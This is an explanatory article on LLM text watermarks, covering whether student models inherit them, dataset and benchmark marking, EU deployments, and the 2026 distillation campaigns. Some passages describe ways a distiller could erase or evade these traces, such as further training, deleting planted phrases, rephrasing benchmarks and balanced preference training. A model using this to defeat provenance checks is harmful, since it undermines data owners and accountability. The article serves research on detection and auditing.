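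Compression to 4 bits doesn't always do so much damage. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) studied a Llama 2 7B model that had learned KGW with a one-token window from a teacher's logits. Three 4-bit quantisation methods, including NF4, left its perplexity between 6.6 and 7.0, compared with 6.6 before. They still detected the watermark in at least 98% of its 200-token passages at a 5% false-positive rate, and the same was true after they pruned half the weights. In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) also found that a learned KGW watermark remained detectable after 8-bit and NF4 quantisation. None of these studies combined a three-token window with a 4-bit method that preserved the student's abilities, so the effect of doing so is unknown.

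Chang and colleagues argue that the trace survives because compression moves the weights mostly at right angles to the watermark direction. Every method moved them over a thousand times further at right angles to it than along it. But in a space with this many dimensions, almost any change is nearly perpendicular to any chosen direction, so the detection rates are better evidence of survival than the geometry.

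### Merging

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, usually by averaging them, to pool their skills without further training. It weakens a watermark that only one of the models has learned. When Gloaguen and colleagues merged their watermarked model in equal parts with the original, the detection rate fell from 99% to 50%, and it fell to 17% when the original had a 70% share.

Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, found an even sharper drop for a learned Gumbel-max watermark in Llama 3.1 8B. An equal merge with the unmarked original reduced detection from 88% to about 7%, at a false-positive rate of 1%. When they simulated merges while the model was learning the watermark, detection after merging was about 88%. This helps a developer who wants an open model to keep its watermark, but not Alice, because Bob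 controls how the student trains.

### Further training on unmarked text

Further training can undo the watermark by the same mechanism through which the student learned it. Suppose distillation raised the student's probability of "your" after "thanks for" from 0.15 to 0.20. If "your" follows those words 15% of the time in the new training text, the average push on its logit is proportional to 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05, which lowers the probability. The correction is strongest in contexts that resemble the new text, and it takes many examples.

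Sander and colleagues tested this on the student from their instruction-tuning experiment with 10% marked data. They fine-tuned it again, with the same settings, on OASST1, a collection of human-written conversations. In the unsupervised open-weight test, the average p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, but the underlying score fell by only about 30%, from 7.9 to 5.6 standard deviations above chance. Alice could make up for the loss with twice as many predictions, if she could find enough windows that she hadn't already counted.

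Gu and colleagues instead looked for the watermark in single passages of the students' own text. They trained three students that had learned a watermark from the teacher's logits for another 2,500 steps on ordinary web text. This was about 41 million tokens, a quarter of what the students had used to learn the watermark. Afterwards, the authorship test no longer detected the watermark in a typical 200-token passage. The web text came from the same collection the students had learned from, so the new training covered the same kinds of context.

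Gloaguen and colleagues measured how quickly the watermark fades. The table shows the share of 200-token news passages in which they detected it at a false-positive rate of 5%. That share starts at 99%.

| New training text | Weights trained | After 500 steps | After 2,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | all | 35% | 22% |
| Web text | adapter | 76% | 52% |
| Maths instructions | all | 75% | 55% |
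| Maths instructions | adapter | 99% | 99% |

Even the lowest figure, 22%, is more than four times the rate expected by chance. It corresponds to an average score of about 0.9 standard deviations above chance per passage, so combining 25 independent passages would still give a p-value of about 10⁻⁵.

The watermark fades fastest in the subject or language of the new training. Scharff and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 8B model that had learned KGW with a one-token window. After training on German instructions, detection at a false-positive rate of 1% fell from 98.8% to 14.0% on German text, and from 98.7% to 35.4% on English. After French training, detection on English text was 52.0%. So if Bob distilled a broad range of Alice's output and later specialised his model, Alice may have a better chance of detecting her watermark if she tests the model outside its speciality.

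A student trained on more watermarked text also keeps the watermark longer. Gloaguen and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to imitate a watermarked teacher on either 40 million or 9 billion tokens. They then trained both for 2,500 steps on maths instructions. At a false-positive rate of 1%, they detected the watermark in 48% of passages from the 40-million-token version and 81% from the 9-billion-token version. After 2,500 steps on web text instead, the figures were 47% and 63%.

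### Continued training of the maths students

Most of these students learned from logits, which Bob wouldn't normally see. Chang and colleagues' maths students learned from sampled solutions, as in distillation through an API. The researchers gave them two kinds of further training:

- **Supervised training** used unmarked text. One set had 1,900 worked answers in code and science, as many as the marked solutions the students had started with. The other had 1,206 answers to maths questions in eight languages.
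- **Reinforcement learning** had the students write their own answers, and a program rewarded the correct ones. The tasks were GSM8K problems, logic puzzles and following instructions.

The table shows the percentage of student models detected with windows of one, two and three tokens, at a false-positive rate of 5%. The gradient and token tests need only API access.

| Further training | Gradient test | Token test | Open-weight test |
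|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, code and science | 3 / 4 / 6 | 39 / 22 / 7 | 92 / 99 / 98 |
| Supervised, multilingual maths | 33 / 27 / 21 | 63 / 36 / 15 | 99 / 100 / 100 |
| Reinforcement, GSM8K | 100 / 100 / 100 | 58 / 40 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Reinforcement, logic puzzles | 100 / 100 / 100 | 57 / 40 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Reinforcement, instructions | 100 / 100 / 100 | 71 / 30 / 10 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

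Training on code and science reduced the gradient test to chance. The token test, which had been much weaker, now did better with short windows, though it still missed most of the students. Bob might do this training anyway, since it raised average GSM8K accuracy by 1 to 5 points. Multilingual maths training raised accuracy by 5 to 7 points and left more of the trace, possibly because the multilingual set was smaller and shared fewer English phrases with the original solutions.

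Reinforcement learning did not weaken the gradient test at this threshold, but it barely changed the students' weights. Supervised training moved them at least ten times as far. Each group also had only 10 to 20 students, and some of the percentages imply that the researchers scored as few as seven. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a three-token window, the gradient test detected only about half of the students after reinforcement learning. It had detected 80% of the larger group used in the compression tests, but with so few students the difference may be chance. The experiment shows that the trace remains readable after a light round of reinforcement learning, but developers of reasoning models often use far more.

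Pan and colleagues (*Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, 2025) and Chang and colleagues also showed that deliberate attempts to remove the trace, before or after training, can weaken or erase it.

### Missing from the text or missing from the weights

The high detection rates in the open-weight column come from the most favourable form of the test, in which Chang and colleagues fed each student the same marked solutions it had trained on. When they used held-out problems instead, detection rates fell by 41 to 87 percentage points.

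Later training can remove a watermark's trace from a model's answers but leave it in the weights, because the answers cover only some of the contexts in which the model can make predictions. Suppose a student model learned from watermarked letters to favour "your" after "thanks for". Later training on other text may make the model rarely write "thanks for", or remove the preference in the contexts where it still uses the phrase. A test of its answers then finds no trace. But if a tester gives the model one of the original letters up to "thanks for", it may still predict "your", because the later training included nothing similar.

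After further training, a model may retain only a memory of particular passages. Chang and colleagues conclude in their main text that the watermark basin survives continued training, but in their appendix they write more cautiously that the open-weight result shows that the students still remember the solutions, "not that the watermark survives in the weights". The cautious reading seems right, because the test did much worse on held-out problems.

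Sander and colleagues' second fine-tuning is better evidence that a general preference can survive, because they tested the student on marked text that was not in its training data. They had trained all the student's weights on about 1.4 million tokens marked with a two-token window, whereas only an adapter was trained for the maths students. Later training also differed in amount and kind between the two experiments, so we can't tell which of these differences preserved the preference.

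This distinction determines which evidence Alice needs. If Bob has continued supervised training and offers only an API, a negative result is only weak evidence that he didn't use her model's output. If she later obtains his weights and has records of his account, she may still be able to show that he did.

### Conditions these studies did not test

None of these studies tested pretraining at the scale of a commercial model, where watermarked text might be a tiny share of trillions of tokens and several further stages of training would follow. In the closest experiment, Gloaguen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 from scratch on about 9 billion tokens. But that model learned from a watermarked teacher's logits at every position, so it had far more exposure to the watermark than a model trained on web data that includes some watermarked pages.

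They also did not follow a watermark through several generations, with each student's output used to train the next. A watermark with a longer window would probably fade faster. One with a three-token window is already hard to find in the first student's text, so a second student would have little to learn from.

The further-training experiments also covered only models of up to about 8 billion parameters, and none of them used SynthID-Text, the scheme behind the watermarks in Gemini and Claude.

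## Marking data on purpose to prove it was trained on

So far, Alice has been a model provider, and the trace in Bob's model was a side effect of the watermark on her model's answers. An author or a benchmark maker can get a similar trace by having a language model rewrite existing text under a watermark:

1. Alice splits her text into passages and asks a language model to rephrase each one without changing its meaning.
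2. While the model writes, the program applies a sampling scheme such as KGW or Gumbel-max with Alice's key.
3. Alice publishes the rewritten version and keeps the original private.
4. When Bob releases a model, she feeds it the published text and checks whether its predictions favour her key's tokens, as in the open-weight test.

Alice always has the exact text that Bob may have used, so this is the supervised case. She can also give each work its own key to find out which ones he used.

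### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of test questions for comparing models. If the questions get into a model's training data, the model's score no longer measures its ability. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.1-8B to rephrase three benchmarks with the KGW watermark, using a two-token window and half the vocabulary marked green. With a delta of 4, one physics question became "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?", in which 73% of the tokens are green.

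They then trained models with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens and inserted the marked benchmarks at 0, 4, 8 or 16 of the 10,000 training steps. The table gives the p-value of the open-weight test and, in brackets, how many percentage points the exposure added to the model's score.

| Exposures | ARC-Easy (112,000 tokens) | ARC-Challenge (64,000 tokens) | MMLU subset (325,000 tokens) |
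|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 10⁻³·⁰ (+4.3) | 0.06 (+3.1) | 10⁻⁵·⁷ (+5.1) |
| 8 | 10⁻⁵·⁵ (+9.5) | 10⁻⁴·⁵ (+9.9) | below 10⁻¹² (+10.2) |
| 16 | below 10⁻¹² (+18.2) | below 10⁻¹² (+24.9) | below 10⁻¹² (+23.5) |

The test was conclusive whenever exposure had raised the score by about ten points. At three to five points, the result depended on the benchmark's length. Smaller models needed more exposures to gain as much, but the p-value for a given gain was about the same across model sizes. Models with 1 billion, 360 million and 135 million parameters gained about six points on the MMLU subset after 4, 8 and 16 exposures respectively, all with p-values near 10⁻⁵.

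Sander and colleagues describe the p-value as an upper bound on the probability that the model is uncontaminated, which is the common misreading of a p-value described earlier.

Longer windows worked better here, unlike in the earlier finding for students of chat models. On ARC-Easy after 16 exposures, the p-value was 10⁻⁶ with a window of zero, 10⁻²⁶ with one token and 10⁻³⁹ with two. The model predicted green tokens 53% of the time in all three cases, because it had memorised the questions themselves. But the test counts each combination of window and token only once, so longer windows left more predictions to score, from 5,000 with a window of zero to 47,000 with a window of two.

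The method is mainly for accidental contamination. A developer who wants to cheat can rephrase the questions again, or train the model to predict only the answers, which are often too short to carry a watermark.

### A single exposure

Many documents appear only once in a training set. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, designed a test for this case. The owner rephrases each document several times, each time under a different key, then publishes one version and keeps the others private. To test a model, the owner computes, for each document,

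d = perplexity of the public version − average perplexity of the private versions

A model that trained on the public versions should predict them better, so d should be negative on average. A paired t-test divides the mean of d by its standard error to check whether the mean is further below zero than chance would explain.

This is a form of membership inference, and the private versions provide the comparison text that such methods usually lack. The original would not work as a comparison, because language models tend to assign higher probability to machine-written text than to human writing, whether or not they have trained on it.

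Rastogi and colleagues continued training Pythia 1B on 6.7 billion tokens that included four benchmarks, each appearing once and making up less than 0.001% of the total. The p-values ranged from 7 × 10⁻⁴ to 7 × 10⁻⁶. They were about 20 to 200 times higher when the benchmarks were rephrased without a watermark. The watermark probably helps because it makes the wording slightly more unusual, and models memorise unusual text more readily.

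To run the test, the owner needs the probability that the suspect model gives each token, which many APIs don't return. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, found that the test's false-positive rate could exceed the intended one when they ran it on uncontaminated models with randomly chosen sets of keys.

The green-token test may have a similar problem. Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026), in *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, found signs that a particular combination of model, documents and key can make the standard p-values invalid, even after careful de-duplication. They instead rank the real key among many unused ones, as in the gradient test. This takes much less computation here because the owner only has to rescore the same predictions for each key, rather than generate new text.

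The ranking corrects for quirks that affect all keys alike. But only the real key shaped the published text, so a bias that comes from the text, like the one in WaterMax, would still make that key stand out. Kirchenbauer and colleagues checked for such a bias by running marked text through models that had trained on the unmarked version. Pooled over many keys, the p-values were close to uniform, though individual keys could still score systematically high.

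They also compared the watermark with membership inference. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on mixtures that included documents about invented events, so that no other training text could contain the same facts. Marked text made up between 0.05% and 6.3% of the training tokens. The watermark test separated trained from untrained models perfectly at high exposure and did little better than chance at the lowest. Methods based on the model's loss were almost perfect except at the very lowest exposures, but they needed comparison text or reference models trained with and without the documents, which an outside data owner rarely has. The watermark was no more sensitive than these methods, so its advantage is that it doesn't need the comparison text or reference models.

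### What rewriting costs

The owner has to publish the rewritten text in place of the original. Fernandez and colleagues give a rewritten passage from *A Christmas Carol* as an example of a good result, with an automatic similarity score of 0.90 out of 1 and a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁵. They say it keeps the tone and content of the original. But it loses the pun in Scrooge's joke to the ghost, "There's more of gravy than of grave about you", which becomes "There's more of gristle than of flesh about you". It also omits the crumb of cheese from the list of things Scrooge might have eaten, and its last sentence no longer makes sense. A novelist would be unlikely to accept these changes.

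Larger models preserved meaning better but left weaker watermarks. Long texts have to be rewritten in chunks. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote 4,000 tokens at once, it began to summarise, and its version was 30% shorter than the original. With chunks of 500 tokens, its version was only 14% shorter, and the typical p-value fell from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻¹⁹⁸. Meaning was preserved less well in other languages than in English. At a high temperature, the similarity score was 0.95 for English Wikipedia articles and 0.84 for Russian ones, though the measure may be less accurate in Russian.

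Code was again the hardest case. With Gumbel-max and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at a temperature of 1, 92% of the rewritten functions passed their tests, but Fernandez and colleagues could detect the watermark in only 3% of those at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. At a temperature of 1.4, only 71% of the functions passed, and they could detect the watermark in 29% of those.

Benchmarks tolerate rewriting better, because a question only has to test the same knowledge. Three Llama models kept the same ranking on ARC-Easy even when 80% of the tokens were green. But on the MMLU subset, the smallest model's score rose from 38% to 42%, and it rose just as much when the rephrasing had no watermark. Scores on a rewritten benchmark are therefore not strictly comparable with scores on the original. Some questions, especially in maths, also stopped making sense after rephrasing. Rephrasing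 with a 70-billion-parameter model fixed some of these, but that model needed a delta of 8 to reach the share of green tokens that the smaller rephrasing model reached with 2.

Rewriting can't protect copies already in circulation. If a novel has been online for ten years, Bob can train on an old copy, and a test won't detect a watermark. If he trains on both versions, his model also learns the original wording of the same passages, which probably weakens the trace. Anyone who has both versions can also see which words changed. The method therefore suits new work, and benchmarks that their makers mark before release.

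### Copyrighted text behind an API

Most commercial models are available only through an API. For this case, *Leave No TRACE* uses Llama-3.1-8B to rewrite a dataset and SynthID-Text to watermark the rewritten text. The owner then sends the dataset's questions to the suspect model, collects 100,000 tokens of answers, and scores the 40,000 tokens where a second model's predictions are least certain for the watermark.

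The experiments used three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters and four datasets of questions or instructions with answers. Eleven of the twelve p-values were below 0.05 and the other was about 0.05. The lowest was 10⁻¹⁷², for a Llama model trained on medical questions. When only half of that training set was marked, the p-value was still below 10⁻³⁰. A model trained on two datasets marked with different keys tested positive for both keys. Further training on a large unmarked collection raised another model's p-value from 10⁻⁹⁴ to 10⁻³⁶.

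These p-values are probably not accurate. *Leave No TRACE* also reports the same test on twelve control models that hadn't trained on the marked data. None of their p-values was below 0.10, which the paper treats as evidence against false positives. But five of the twelve rounded to 1.00, and only about 1 in 200 valid p-values should be that high. The likely cause is repetition, since the published algorithm has no step that removes repeated combinations of window and token. With other keys, the repeats could produce false positives instead.

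The method also did less well in an independent comparison. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, with five runs for each combination. At a false-positive rate of 5%, which would flag about 3 of the 60 runs by chance, TRACE detected 36 and counting green tokens in the model's answers detected 10.

Their own method detected 58, without changing how a model samples its words. The owner's key is a random set of 250 pairs of common words, such as "primarily" and "occurs". When a sentence contains one word of a pair, a language model edits it to include the other if it can do so naturally. The edits don't require access to the model's probabilities, so the owner can use any commercial model. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.

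To test a suspect model, they ask it for 20,000 exam questions and count the pairs that occur together unusually often. If 2% of all possible pairs do, about 5 of the 250 secret pairs should be among them by chance, and finding 15 would have a p-value of about 2 in 10,000. Like the ranking of keys, this calculation remains valid even if the answers are repetitive. The method still worked when the marked questions made up less than 5% of the training tokens. The comparison with rival methods favours it somewhat, since they had to use a weaker model for rewriting.

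*SLIM* (2026) is for owners who control only a tiny part of the training data. It pairs nearly identical openings with very different continuations, which confuses the trained model in a recognisable way. Huang and colleagues object that this distorts the meaning of the text, making the method unsuitable for benchmarks.

### Learned in training or looked up

A model can also reproduce a watermark from text it never trained on. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents when a question arrives and adds the best matches to the model's prompt. The model is likely to reuse some phrases from those documents, so if they are watermarked, its answer is likely to carry a weak form of the mark.

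*Ward* (2024) uses this effect to find out whether a RAG system's collection includes an owner's documents. The owner rewrites the documents with KGW, asks the system ordinary questions about them, and tests the combined answers for the watermark. The experiments used GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, typically with three retrieved documents per question. In some, the model had instructions not to repeat its sources word for word. Several simpler methods worked in an easy setting, but only *Ward* worked consistently in a hard one.

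A positive API-only test could therefore result from retrieval rather than training. The usual safeguard is to skip any window that appears in the prompt, but the owner can't see the retrieved passages the program adds to the prompt, so doesn't know which windows to skip. If the weights are public, the owner can rule out retrieval by running the model without a search system. Otherwise, the owner could switch off web search where the product allows it, or take the documents offline and test again later. A trace from training would remain, while one from retrieval should fade as the documents leave the system's collection.

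### A planted phrase

Model providers can also rewrite their models' answers after sampling. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solve maths problems, then had a second model rewrite the solutions. The second model hid an irrelevant statement such as "x137 = 666" in 10% of them. To test whether another model was trained on these solutions, the provider prompts it with "x137 =" and looks for 666 in the output.

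The table shows how often this worked with 5 and with 20 queries, on students trained on the rewritten solutions and on models not trained on them.

| Student | Detected, 5 queries | Detected, 20 queries | False alarms, 5 queries | False alarms, 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

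A token count needs hundreds of thousands of tokens to perform as well. In the same experiment, KGW detected neither Llama student, but 20 answers are far too few to test it fairly.

Each rate comes from 100 trials with different prompts, so the false-alarm figures are weak evidence of how often other models that weren't trained on the marked data would complete the phrase. A provider could get a proper p-value by drawing the number at random from a large range and registering it before releasing any answers. A model that wasn't trained on those answers would then have a small, known chance of producing the number. The number 666 is a poor choice because a model might produce it without that training.

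Ma and colleagues found that the phrase survived paraphrasing of the solutions. It also survived a filter that deleted the three tokens on either side of every equals sign, which badly damaged the student's maths. They assume the distiller doesn't know what to look for. But a phrase that appears in one solution out of ten, on unrelated problems, should be easy to find by counting repeats, and a distiller who found it could delete it without harming anything else. Honest customers would also receive solutions containing a meaningless line.

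### Marks passed through scores

A student model can learn from a stronger model without seeing any of its text. In one form of reinforcement learning, the student writes several answers to each question, the stronger model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts a mark in the scores.

The provider chooses a few features on which good answers differ, and secretly scores one option higher for each. In Python, for example, a programmer can write text in single or double quotes. If the provider prefers double quotes, a program that deserves 80 out of 100 gets 85 with double quotes and 75 with single quotes. Answers that deserve less than 60 keep their ordinary score. The student compares 16 of its own answers at a time, so over thousands of questions it gradually uses double quotes more often.

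With one preference, students agreed with the provider's choice 6 to 65 percentage points more often than students trained on ordinary scores. The largest student, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, learned preferences between solution methods, such as doing geometry with or without coordinates. The marks changed accuracy by at most about two points, and usually raised it.

To test a model, the provider sends it up to 500 new problems for each of four preferences. Each correct answer counts +1 if it follows the preference and −1 if it does the opposite, and all other answers count 0. The provider compares the average with those of 100 reference models, half trained on ordinary scores and half on scores with unrelated preferences. All eight marked students averaged between 0.066 and 0.083, above the highest reference average of 0.015, for a p-value of 1/101. None of 40 further control models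 from other model families crossed the threshold.

Eight students and 40 controls are enough to show that the effect is real, but the error rates remain uncertain. With no false alarms in 40 controls, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 7%. Four two-sided preferences also allow only 16 combinations. Li and colleagues require any two registered combinations to differ in at least two places, so at most eight providers can register. The reference models are also hard to produce. They have to start from the same model as the suspect and train on the same data, which the provider may not know, and training 100 of them took 16 to 20 million scored answers.

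Ordinary further training barely affected the preferences for solution methods. After 1,024 steps on general conversations, the effect in the Qwen student fell only from 15.4 to 15.2 percentage points. Rewarding the opposite preferences for 2,048 steps reduced it to 1.8 points, but a distiller would have to know the provider's choices. Training on a balanced mix of both preferences left an effect of 7.2 points, and for this a distiller would only have to guess which features carry the mark.

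## Watermarks in use and what a positive test would prove

Three of the largest AI companies have adopted text watermarks. Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024, Anthropic began marking Claude's text in August 2026, and OpenAI announced a watermark for ChatGPT in October. Anthropic and OpenAI acted to comply with a European law that aims to protect readers from deception, so any help the watermarks give against distillation is a side effect.

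### The European rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as artificial. This duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Providers that don't sign have to convince the authorities that their own methods are adequate. By 18 November, the Commission had counted 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

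The code is less strict about text than about other media. According to the law firm Freshfields, most content needs two layers of marking, but free-form text needs only one because it can't carry metadata. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports that signatories must offer detection free of charge. But another law firm, PLMJ, notes that the code restricts watermark detection in free-form text to specialists, because detection is less reliable there.

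### What Anthropic and OpenAI have deployed

Every Claude model launched since 2 August carries the watermark worldwide, and users can't turn it off. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* shows that by November Anthropic had also added it to many older models. The watermark applies to text from the API and cloud partners, the channels a distiller would normally use. One older model, Sonnet 4.6, may not carry it reliably when a customer changes the temperature.

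Anthropic says detection works poorly on short passages, and that factual text and code leave little room for the watermark. If Claude only corrects someone's grammar, its changes may be too few to detect. A translation by Claude carries the watermark throughout, because Claude chooses every word. Anthropic also says the watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, an organisation or a conversation.

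In August, the company promised a detection API "soon". By November, it had a private preview for regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups, and businesses that must check their own Claude output. On 20 November, Stellman (2026) pointed out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still couldn't test a text.

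OpenAI had signed the code by the end of July, but in early September its compliance page still listed watermarks only for images and audio. It announced a text watermark on 5 October in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, and is giving researchers access to the detector first. The system, textGrain, covers ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU, while API customers anywhere can turn it on, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*. This makes it a poor defence against distillation, because a developer who collects training data through the API can leave it off.

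In its own tests, OpenAI detected the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17% (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic and Google each described large attempts to distil their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

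| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers | synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, request metadata |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agents, coding, computer use | metadata that matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | agentic coding, tool use | metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its product plans |

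None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attempt as it happened. It attributes such attempts in general to researchers and private companies but names none.

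Neither company mentions watermark evidence. Anthropic introduced its watermark six months later, so it couldn't have contributed. Google already had a watermark in its consumer products, but Google caught the campaign by monitoring incoming prompts. A watermark test would have needed a finished student model.

A watermark test would complement account records, which can show who collected the answers but don't prove that a particular model trained on them. The test can connect a model to marked text, but it doesn't show who collected that text.

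MiniMax's campaign was large enough to give a student plenty of text to learn from. If its exchanges averaged 500 tokens, they totaled 6.5 billion tokens, while 1.4 million watermarked tokens were enough for a positive result in the instruction-tuning experiment. But much of the campaign concerned code. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) ran the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models and could barely detect it in code, with AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.57. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical with and without the watermark. A student trained on such code would have far less of the watermark to learn per token than one trained on prose.

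### From a low p-value to an accusation

A valid test with a very low p-value shows that Bob's model has learned preferences that match Alice's key. To show that Bob broke a contract, Alice also has to establish that he obtained the text under her terms and that those terms forbade the training.

Google's terms prohibit distilling Gemini without permission, but Google also sells distillation services to its cloud customers. A student model trained with permission would carry the same trace as one trained without it.

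Marked text can also reach Bob without any contract between him and Alice. Users post chatbot answers on web forums, where Bob's program may collect them. He may download a dataset someone else built from Alice's answers, in which case any breach of contract may be theirs. Or he may license an archive from a publisher whose editors use Claude. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* points out that a press release written by a person could carry the watermark even if Claude only cleaned it up or translated it. The publisher could still own the whole archive and have the right to license it, since, as Anthropic says, the watermark doesn't change who owns a text.

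People who don't hold the key can also imitate a watermark, so marked text doesn't necessarily come from Alice's model.

### How much stray text would register

Researchers have planted marked text in training data, but they haven't measured what a model picks up from ordinary exposure on the web. The instruction-tuning experiment allows a rough estimate. About 46% of the tokens in its marked text were green, judging by the p-value of 10⁻⁶ for a 100-token passage, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

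Suppose 1% of Bob's training data is stray text with this watermark. A model that reproduced the mixture perfectly would write

0.99 × 25% + 0.01 × 46% = 25.21%

green tokens. Over the 600,000 tokens that the API-only test scored, this is about 3.8 standard deviations above chance, for a p-value of about 1 in 10,000.

The actual students learned much less. With 10% of the data marked, the same calculation predicts 27.1% green tokens, but the student's average p-value corresponds to about 25.24%, roughly a ninth of the predicted excess over chance. If the same proportion applied with 1% of the data marked, the student would score only 0.4 standard deviations above chance, and Alice would see nothing unusual.

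A large commercial model might learn more from the same share. If it trained on 10 trillion tokens, 1% would be 100 billion marked tokens, and the common windows would appear in its training data far more often than in a fine-tuned student's. Later training might erase part of the effect. So incidental exposure could explain a weak positive result, and that explanation will become more plausible as marked text accumulates on the web.

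Alice can separate the two explanations if she has Bob's weights and kept her records. She can run the open-weight test on the answers she gave to the suspected accounts, then on answers about similar subjects that she gave to other customers. Stray text should raise both scores by about the same amount. If Bob trained on the answers she gave to the suspected accounts, the first score should be much higher, as in the supervised tests of the instruction-tuning experiment.

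A large difference would be hard to explain by stray text, unless the suspects had published their answers. Alice would still need the account records to connect Bob to those accounts.

### Who can check a test with a secret key

Alice can't publish her key to let others repeat the test, because anyone who had it could find and remove the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues object to a similar problem with text detectors, where the company that makes the accusation also sets the threshold, decides who may use the detector and settles disputes. Bob would be in the same position as a writer whom the detector had wrongly flagged.

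A secret key also allows a form of cheating. If Alice tries 1,000 keys on Bob's model and reports only the best result, she should expect a p-value of about 0.001 even if he is innocent. An independent auditor could prevent this by using decoy keys:

1. Before Alice releases any marked text, she publishes a cryptographic hash of her key. This doesn't reveal the key but stops her from substituting another one later.
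2. When she accuses Bob, she gives the key to the auditor, who checks it against the hash and confirms that her model's public output carries the watermark.
3. The auditor draws 999 decoy keys at random and runs the same test with all 1,000.
4. The auditor repeats the procedure on models that developers released before Alice began watermarking, which can't have learned from her marked text.

If the real key ranks first for Bob's model but has ordinary ranks for the older models, chance and a badly behaved key are unlikely explanations. Decoys can't show how the marked text reached Bob, so the result could still come from incidental exposure rather than distillation.

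Nemecek and colleagues point out that no accredited body exists to audit providers' keys. They also ask providers to disclose their watermark settings and to release comparable text with and without the watermark. A company could do both on its own.

Another option is a publicly detectable watermark, which anyone can check with a public key but only the provider can create. This would make it easier to verify who generated a text, but it would probably be useless for detecting whether a model was trained on that text. A student model that wrote new text with a valid watermark would be forging it, which such a scheme prevents.

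Alice could learn more about how Bob got the text by giving each customer a different key. Nemecek and colleagues note that a provider could then trace a text by checking which key fits, without adding any information to the text. Anthropic says its watermark can't identify users, but outsiders can't inspect how it assigns keys. Separate keys would also weaken the trace in a student model trained on text from many accounts, just as the trace weakened when Gu and colleagues split their training data between two keys.

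### An audit of Claude without the key

Outsiders can still look for signs that a model has a watermark. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, asked Claude models to write a short sentence opening, a 40-digit number and then one of four fruits. The numbers differed only in their last digit. A model without a watermark may choose kiwis more often than plums, but the last digit should have little effect on its choice. With a watermark, each number can produce a different window and make a different fruit more likely, whatever the sentence opening.

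An earlier test by other researchers, which has the model copy the number from the prompt, found nothing in ten attempts on Claude Fable 5.1. Desyatirikov showed on an open model how such a test could miss a watermark. If the watermarking program skips windows that already appear in the prompt, it does not watermark the copied number, which is the text being tested. The new version of the test therefore showed the digits with spaces between them and asked the model to write them without spaces.

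The table shows by how many percentage points the most popular fruit's share varied with the last digit, and whether Anthropic listed the model as watermarked at the time.

| Model | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57 (watermarked) | not tested |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 (unmarked) | 47 (watermarked) |
| Haiku 4.5 | 7 (unmarked) | 13 (watermarked) |
| Sonnet 5.5 | not tested | 48 (watermarked) |
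| Haiku 5.5 | not tested | 39 (watermarked) |

The September result for Fable was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance, because the model refused 44% of the requests and refused some digits more than others. An unmarked open model also varied by 59 points in the same test, so a large variation doesn't prove a watermark is present.

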